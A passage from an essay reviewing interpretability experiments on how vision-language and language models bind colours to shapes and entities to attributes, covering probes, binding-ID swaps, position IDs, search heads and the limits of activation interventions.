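Koishigarina and colleagues next asked whether the right caption could be recovered without retraining CLIP. CLIP normally scores a caption by taking the dot product of the image vector *i* and the text vector *t*, written *i*ᵀ*t*. They learned a matrix *A* that transforms the text vector first, which makes the score *i*ᵀ*At*. With this one change, the model chose the correct caption 94% to 97% of the time.

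The image and text vectors must both have held the pairings before the matrix was applied, in forms that CLIP's ordinary comparison could not match. If the text vector held only a list of features, the correct and swapped captions would have the same vector, and every matrix would give them the same score. If the image vector held only a list of features, a picture of a red cube and blue sphere would have the same vector as one with the colours swapped, so the model would prefer the same caption for both and be right only half the time. The probes' weights support this conclusion. Before the matrix was applied, the weights that read colours from images had little in common with those that read them from text (a similarity of 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 means identical). Afterwards, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.78.

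The improvement was smaller with photographs, where accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%. Part of the gain might have come from the matrix learning which captions sound unnatural, since models can often reject a rearranged caption without seeing the picture. That shortcut was not available with the solid shapes, because the researchers had assigned their colours at random.

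Koishigarina and colleagues found a similar result with a search task. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vector to tell whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP did no better than chance at choosing between captions. A classifier could in principle succeed without information about which colour belongs to which shape, by detecting slightly more red than the cubes account for, but with 35 objects it would have to measure the amounts very precisely.

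LLaVA-1.5, which receives its images through a CLIP encoder, did poorly on the same kind of search in Campbell and colleagues' experiments. Even when LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers that there is no red sphere, a simple probe may be able to detect one from the encoder's activations. The probe cannot show whether the language model failed to use that information or was unable to use it in that form.

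## Changing a model's activations to see whether it uses bound representations

A probe may detect a red sphere in a model's activations even when the model answers that there isn't one. To learn which activations an answer depends on, researchers have to change them and see how the answer changes. When Li and colleagues shuffled part of each patch token, a classifier became worse at outlining objects, but many kinds of damage could have that effect. An intervention is more informative if researchers can predict the particular wrong answer it will cause.

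Suppose a model is shown a picture of a red square and a blue circle, and it attaches a label to the features of each object, so that red and square both have label 0 and blue and circle both have label 1. When asked for the square's colour, it reports the colour with the same label as the square. If a researcher swaps the labels on the two colours but not the colours themselves, the model should call the square blue. If the researcher also swaps the labels on the shapes, red and square match again, and the model should go back to "red". Random changes of the same size should not change the answer.

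### Binding IDs in text

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, devised this test for language models, which face the same problem with words. In their main task, a passage stated that Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lived. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a vector, the binding ID, to its activations at each name and each country. It then answers by finding the country whose ID goes with the name's ID. On this hypothesis, the activation at the country *a* in pair *k* is

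*Z* = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) is the ID. Activations at names have the same form, with their own set of vectors.

Researchers can't observe *b*(*k*) directly, but they can estimate the difference between two IDs. They average the activation at the second country over many passages and subtract the average at the first. The same countries appear in both places, so *f*(*a*) cancels and *b*(1) − *b*(0) remains. To swap the two IDs, they add this difference to the first country's activation and subtract it from the second's.

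After the researchers swapped the binding IDs, the language model (a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA) placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The answers barely changed when the researchers altered the position information so that the two names appeared to trade places, so the IDs were not just a record of word order. Every sufficiently large model they tested from two families used binding IDs. But in one question-answering task, the model relied on a different mechanism, which they call "direct binding".

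Binding IDs of this kind are a form of late joining. The name and the country stay at separate tokens, and the model joins them when a question requires it. Their IDs are different vectors, so the model also has to match them. This arrangement is close to the borderline case in Clark's account of binding.

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, repeated the test with pictures, using LLaVA-OneVision-7B. A picture might show a green sphere and a red cube. The text said that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I, and the model had to say which item the sphere contained. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy for questions about the first and second person or object.

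| IDs exchanged | Feng and Steinhardt, text only | Saravanan and colleagues, picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| On the names, or on the objects in the picture | 0%, 1% | 0%, 5% |
| On the countries, or on the items | 0%, 3% | 5%, 0% |
| On both | 97%, 99% | 100%, 95% |
| On both, using random vectors | 97%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Both sets of results closely match the predictions. Swapping the IDs on the colour words in the text had no effect. By the time the question arrived, the model had apparently linked the sphere's patches directly to the letter P and no longer needed the word "green".

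These swaps test the link between an object in a picture and a letter in a sentence. The model must have used the sphere's colour to set up that link, but the swaps don't show how it first joined green with sphere.

### Looking up a feature by its location

Assouel and colleagues studied links within the picture in seven open models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. In the basic task, a picture might contain an orange triangle and a purple triangle. The prompt mentioned the orange one and broke off, and the model had to continue with the purple one. They found three sets of attention heads that act in sequence to carry out the task.

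1. As the model processes the words "orange triangle", one set of heads finds the matching patches and copies a marker of their location to those words (layers 12 to 16).
2. At the last word of the prompt, another set uses that marker to select the location of the object not yet mentioned (layers 18 and 19).
3. A final set searches for the patches at the selected location and copies their features, so that the model can write "purple" (layers 20 to 27).

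Assouel and colleagues call the marker a position ID. To find the heads, they ran the model on a second picture in which the triangles had swapped places, then copied the output of individual heads into the run on the first picture. A head from the first set would then supply the purple triangle's location instead of the orange one's. The model should therefore treat the purple triangle as already mentioned and write "orange" again. The researchers scored each head by how far its copied output pushed the model towards this mistake.

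They then edited the IDs directly by estimating the average head output for each ID from many examples, subtracting the current ID's average and adding the other's. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, this changed the answer as predicted more than 79% of the time, for every model and all three sets of heads. That figure comes from the best of many combinations of edit strength and number of heads, so it doesn't measure how well the method works with typical settings.

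In the most direct test of binding, Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape. Attention finds a patch by its key and copies information from its value. They swapped the IDs in the keys of two objects' patches but left the values unchanged. In an earlier version of the paper, which used only Qwen2-VL and pictures of four objects, they report that the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time when they edited layers 21 to 28. Editing earlier layers, or all layers at once, was far less effective.

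This result is strong evidence that the model uses location to link a shape with its colour. It finds the square's location, then reads the colour from the patches with that location's ID. This is what we would expect if the model joins colour and shape late, by location. However, the patches could also contain colour and shape already joined, since each object covered only four of them. The question asked only for a colour, so the answer can't show whether the model would have read the shape from the same patches. A researcher could test this by making the same swap and asking the model to describe the whole object.

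The IDs are more abstract than coordinates, at least in some models. Assouel and colleagues placed an object at the centre of a three-by-three grid and grouped it with three more objects, so that it was at the top left of the group in some pictures and the bottom right in others. In the Qwen models, the ID depended more on the object's place in the group than on its place in the picture. The difference was less clear in the LLaVA models.

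The models also seem to use the same IDs for different tasks. IDs estimated from the description task improved answers to questions such as which colour was directly left of a given object, in all five models that had room to improve. In a counting task, disabling the 250 highest-scoring of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,560 heads reduced accuracy to zero, while disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. The counting result is weaker evidence about binding, because the highest-scoring heads include those that fetch features from the image, and a model without them might fail at almost any question about a picture.

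### Interference between location markers

Assouel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the models' mistakes. They compared pictures in which every object had its own colour and shape with pictures in which objects shared colours and shapes. When objects shared these features, the models were much less accurate and their activations represented locations less distinctly.

This may be because an attention head outputs a weighted average of the information it attends to. Suppose a head's query is for a red square, and the head gives 60% of its weight to the red square, 20% to a red circle and 20% to a blue square. The location it passes on is then a mixture of the three objects' locations.

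The researchers tested whether poor location markers caused the mistakes. They recorded the output of the selection heads on pictures with distinct features, averaged it for each location, and inserted these averages while the model processed pictures with shared features.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, markers replaced | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
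| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Replacing the markers helped every model, so poor location markers cause some of the errors. But it closed only half of the gap in one model and less than half in the other three, even though the inserted marker gives the model the correct location of the missing object, which is a large part of the answer. The results therefore only partly support Assouel and colleagues' conclusion that binding failures can be traced directly to this mechanism.

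It is also unclear how many of the errors were binding errors. The pictures with shared features contained every combination of their colours and shapes, for example all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, so any wrong answer made up of those features names an object in the picture. A model that answers "red square" when the missing object is a red circle may have paired red with the wrong shape or repeated an object from the prompt.

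### Where the location markers come from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether the vision encoder or the language model creates these markers. They first confirmed the order of the steps. In one example, the picture showed three squares in a row, and the correct answer was red, the colour of the leftmost square. They replaced the model's activation at the last word of the question with the activation from a different picture and question, where the answer was the third square, which was black.

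In Qwen2-VL-7B, the replacement had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, it made the model answer "blue", the colour of the third square in the original picture. From layer 23, it made the model answer "black". The activation at the last word therefore specified which square to look at before it specified that square's colour.

Cui and colleagues then trained linear probes on the visual tokens as they entered the language model. The probes identified each object's place in the row almost perfectly, so the encoder had already supplied this information. They also gave the same result for background patches in line with an object. In the simplest pictures, the three objects were always in the same places, so a probe could have learned horizontal position instead of the order of the objects.

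Cui and colleagues swapped activations in five models and conclude that the encoder's widespread location signal influences the answer more than the markers the language model builds on the objects' own patches. This qualifies Assouel and colleagues' claim that position IDs are stored locally in those patches. It also fits Saravanan and colleagues' finding that swaps worked best when they included a margin of three tokens on every side of an object, which increased the swapped area from 25 tokens to 121.

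If the marker covers empty background, it looks more like a label for a region of the picture than for an object. Even so, when Cui and colleagues amplified the marker across all the image tokens in ordinary photographs, this corrected up to 55% of the answers about spatial relations that models had previously got wrong.

### Searching one object at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues trace binding errors to the way a model encodes features. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four colours and four shapes, and measured how similar its activations were for each pair of the 16 combinations. If the model encodes colour and shape separately, its activations for a red T should partly resemble those for a red L. If it has a unique code for each combination, they should resemble only those for another red T. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with those predicted by separate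 encoding and 0.63 with those predicted by unique codes.

A code made entirely of separate features would also score about 0.63 against the pattern for unique codes, so that score needn't mean that the model uses some unique codes too. In the ideal pattern for separate features, each letter is identical to itself, half similar to the six that share one feature with it, and unrelated to the other nine. In the ideal pattern for unique codes, each letter is similar only to itself. The two patterns correlate at √0.4, or about 0.63. The result therefore favours separate features more clearly than the two figures suggest, but it doesn't mean that the features are unbound, because a patch token that contains both "red" and "T" links them by location.

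Representing features separately allows interference, which would help explain why the model attends mostly to objects that share a feature with the target when it searches. Haputhanthri and colleagues asked whether attending to one object at a time would help, as Treisman and Gelade proposed it does for people.

One study examined Molmo-7B, whose developers had trained it to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before giving an answer. They had not trained its attention to follow the coordinates, but as the model wrote each pair, its attention concentrated on the corresponding object. The match was closest in layer 19.

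The researchers then swapped attention patterns between steps. When the model was about to point to one object, giving it the attention pattern for another made it more likely to write the other object's coordinates. This effect also peaked in layer 19, where it came from a few heads that Haputhanthri and colleagues call search heads.

The model also tracked its progress. When the researchers redirected it to an object later in its usual order, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. When they redirected it to an earlier object, it did not start again from that point. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads, and disabling even a few of them greatly reduced its accuracy, while disabling random heads did not.

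Haputhanthri and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL either to answer directly or to point to each object and describe it before answering. In the search task, both copies became nearly perfect on pictures with one target. Only the copy that pointed remained accurate with more targets, although extra targets should make the task easier. In the counting task, the untrained model's accuracy was extremely low when it had to point first. After training on pictures with up to ten objects, the copy that pointed did well on pictures with 11 to 15, while the accuracy of the copy that answered directly fell to 0%.

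Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that learning to point eliminates binding errors. The tests don't establish that, because they measure overall accuracy and not how often a model gives one object's feature to another. The model may have scored 0% simply because it had only been trained on correct answers of ten or less and so never answered "12", however well it represented the objects. The search result is better evidence because the model had learned to answer "true", but pictures full of targets also look very different from the training pictures.

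### Serial attention or piecing a scene together

A model that writes coordinates one object at a time resembles a person who attends to each item in turn. It also resembles Virgil, who had to piece his cat together from its parts.

The comparison with serial attention is based on evidence from inside the model, where attention settles on one object and changing that focus changes what the model writes. In the counting experiments, the model did best when it wrote an object's coordinates immediately before describing it. It did less well when it described the object first or wrote dots in place of the coordinates, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Choosing a location first seems to help the model collect the right features.

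However, the model produces an explicit list, such as a position, then "T", then "gray", and it can reach the final answer by checking that list, without any lasting representation of a grey T. MM reasoned about shaded spheres in a similarly explicit way. The model may also assemble the description from separate look-ups, one for the shape and another for the colour.

A further intervention could help distinguish these readings. In the search task, the model writes an object's shape before its colour. After it has written the shape, a researcher could redirect the search heads to a different object. The model should still write the first object's colour if it had already formed an object representation, but the second object's colour if it looks up each attribute separately.

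Another test would be to change "gray" to "blue" in the model's written list and see whether the final answer changes with it. If it does, the answer depends on the text. A researcher could also have the trained model answer without pointing. If its pairing was still better than before training, that would suggest that training had improved its visual processing and not merely taught it a useful procedure. Haputhanthri and colleagues report none of these tests.

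A model that answers immediately may still be piecing the scene together. Assouel and colleagues' three stages and the change from location to colour that Cui and colleagues found all happened inside the network before it began its answer.

### Two studies from September 2026

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, tested four newer models, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Gemma 4. In one task, the models had to name the colour of an outlined object among four to eight coloured shapes. Without written reasoning, they were right 98.0% to 99.9% of the time.

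The researchers then paired images that differed only in the correct answer, and replaced all the image-token activations for one with those for the other. As a control, they used activations from an unrelated image with the same answer as the original. In early and middle layers, the matched replacement raised the score of the other image's answer more often than the control did. The effect was less consistent at the last layer they tested, although for some tasks a probe could still read the correct answer from late layers. Evidently, information can remain in the image tokens after the model has stopped using it from there.

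Replacing the activations of every image token confirms that the models use them, but it reveals little about binding because it changes colours, shapes, locations and any object representations together. The result would be the same whether the models use object representations or join the features late. The colour task also had only 22 to 25 usable pairs per model, and the researchers counted how often scores moved in the right direction rather than how often the answer changed.

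In a harder task, models had to say which side of a picture contained more red circles among partly hidden red and blue shapes. The two images in each pair had the same overall numbers of each colour and shape, so a system with only a feature list could get both right at most 25% of the time. The models averaged 21.0% when they answered directly and 61.8% with written reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B improved most, from 36% to 89%. Written reasoning helped, but the task also requires recognising partly hidden shapes and comparing two counts, so the models may not have improved at pairing colours with shapes.

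In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) asked whether a model that gives a wrong answer might still hold the right pairing. Their models were text-only. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight tasks, added some random text, and asked for the task paired with one of the nouns.

When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe recovered the correct task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks. When the researchers changed the noun in the question without changing the list, the probe's output tended to change to match, so it can't have depended only on which tasks were in the list. But the probe still missed the correct pairing in most of the failures.

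Ravulapalli and colleagues next shifted the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. This raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. The largest gain was in Pythia-1.4B, from 32% to 75%. Random changes of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of the errors. The method also made some correct answers wrong, as many as 36% of them in one model.

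The repair shows that a researcher can use the decoded pairing to correct the model. It doesn't show that the model was close to using the pairing on its own, because the intervention pushes it towards a particular answer wherever that answer came from. The probe result is more relevant to vision. Like Koishigarina and colleagues' probes on CLIP, it suggests that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the pairing is missing. Finding out how often vision-language models fail in this way would require repeating the experiment with pictures.

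### Limits of interventions

An intervention can put a model into a state that no real picture would produce. In the final version of their paper, Assouel and colleagues swapped the IDs in the keys by adding twice the estimated difference between them. Adding the difference once would turn the first object's ID into the second's, so adding it twice overshoots by the same amount. The doubling doesn't seem essential here, since the earlier version of the paper added the difference only once and had success rates of 93% to 99% in Qwen2-VL.

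Large changes to activations can also alter answers for reasons unrelated to what the changes represent. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes adding location vectors to the activations for object words, which reversed a median of 64.6% of the models' answers about where things were. Random vectors of the same length also reversed some answers, though considerably fewer, so the researchers would have overestimated the effect of location without this control.

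The result depends on which tokens' activations a researcher replaces. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports experiments on nine vision-language models, using pictures that conflicted with the answer the model would otherwise tend to give. Replacing the activation at the last token, the usual method in research on language models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged. Replacing the activations at every token had a very different effect, so someone who tried only the last token might have concluded that the layer being tested had no influence on the answer.

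Even a precise swap can have more than one explanation. In the experiments with grids and rows, each object had its own location, so the results would be the same whether the model labelled objects or locations. Testing the model on two patterns that fill the same region, as in Cohen's example, would distinguish these explanations. If the model can still match each pattern's colour with its tilt, and a swap exchanges only those colours, then the model can't be labelling the patterns by location alone.

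Researchers also tend to study cases where a model succeeds. Cui and colleagues ran their main swaps only on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, as did Xu, Tiwari and Zhang. Such tests explain how correct answers arise, but errors may arise through a different mechanism.

All of these models are open. Outside researchers can't change the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which did well in Wick's search test. There is some reason to expect a similar mechanism in them, because Assouel and colleagues found the same three stages in vision-language models from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, the largest they tested, and Feng and Steinhardt found that binding IDs in text became more reliable as models grew. But a larger model could also have object representations that smaller ones lack, and researchers couldn't tell this from its answers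 alone.
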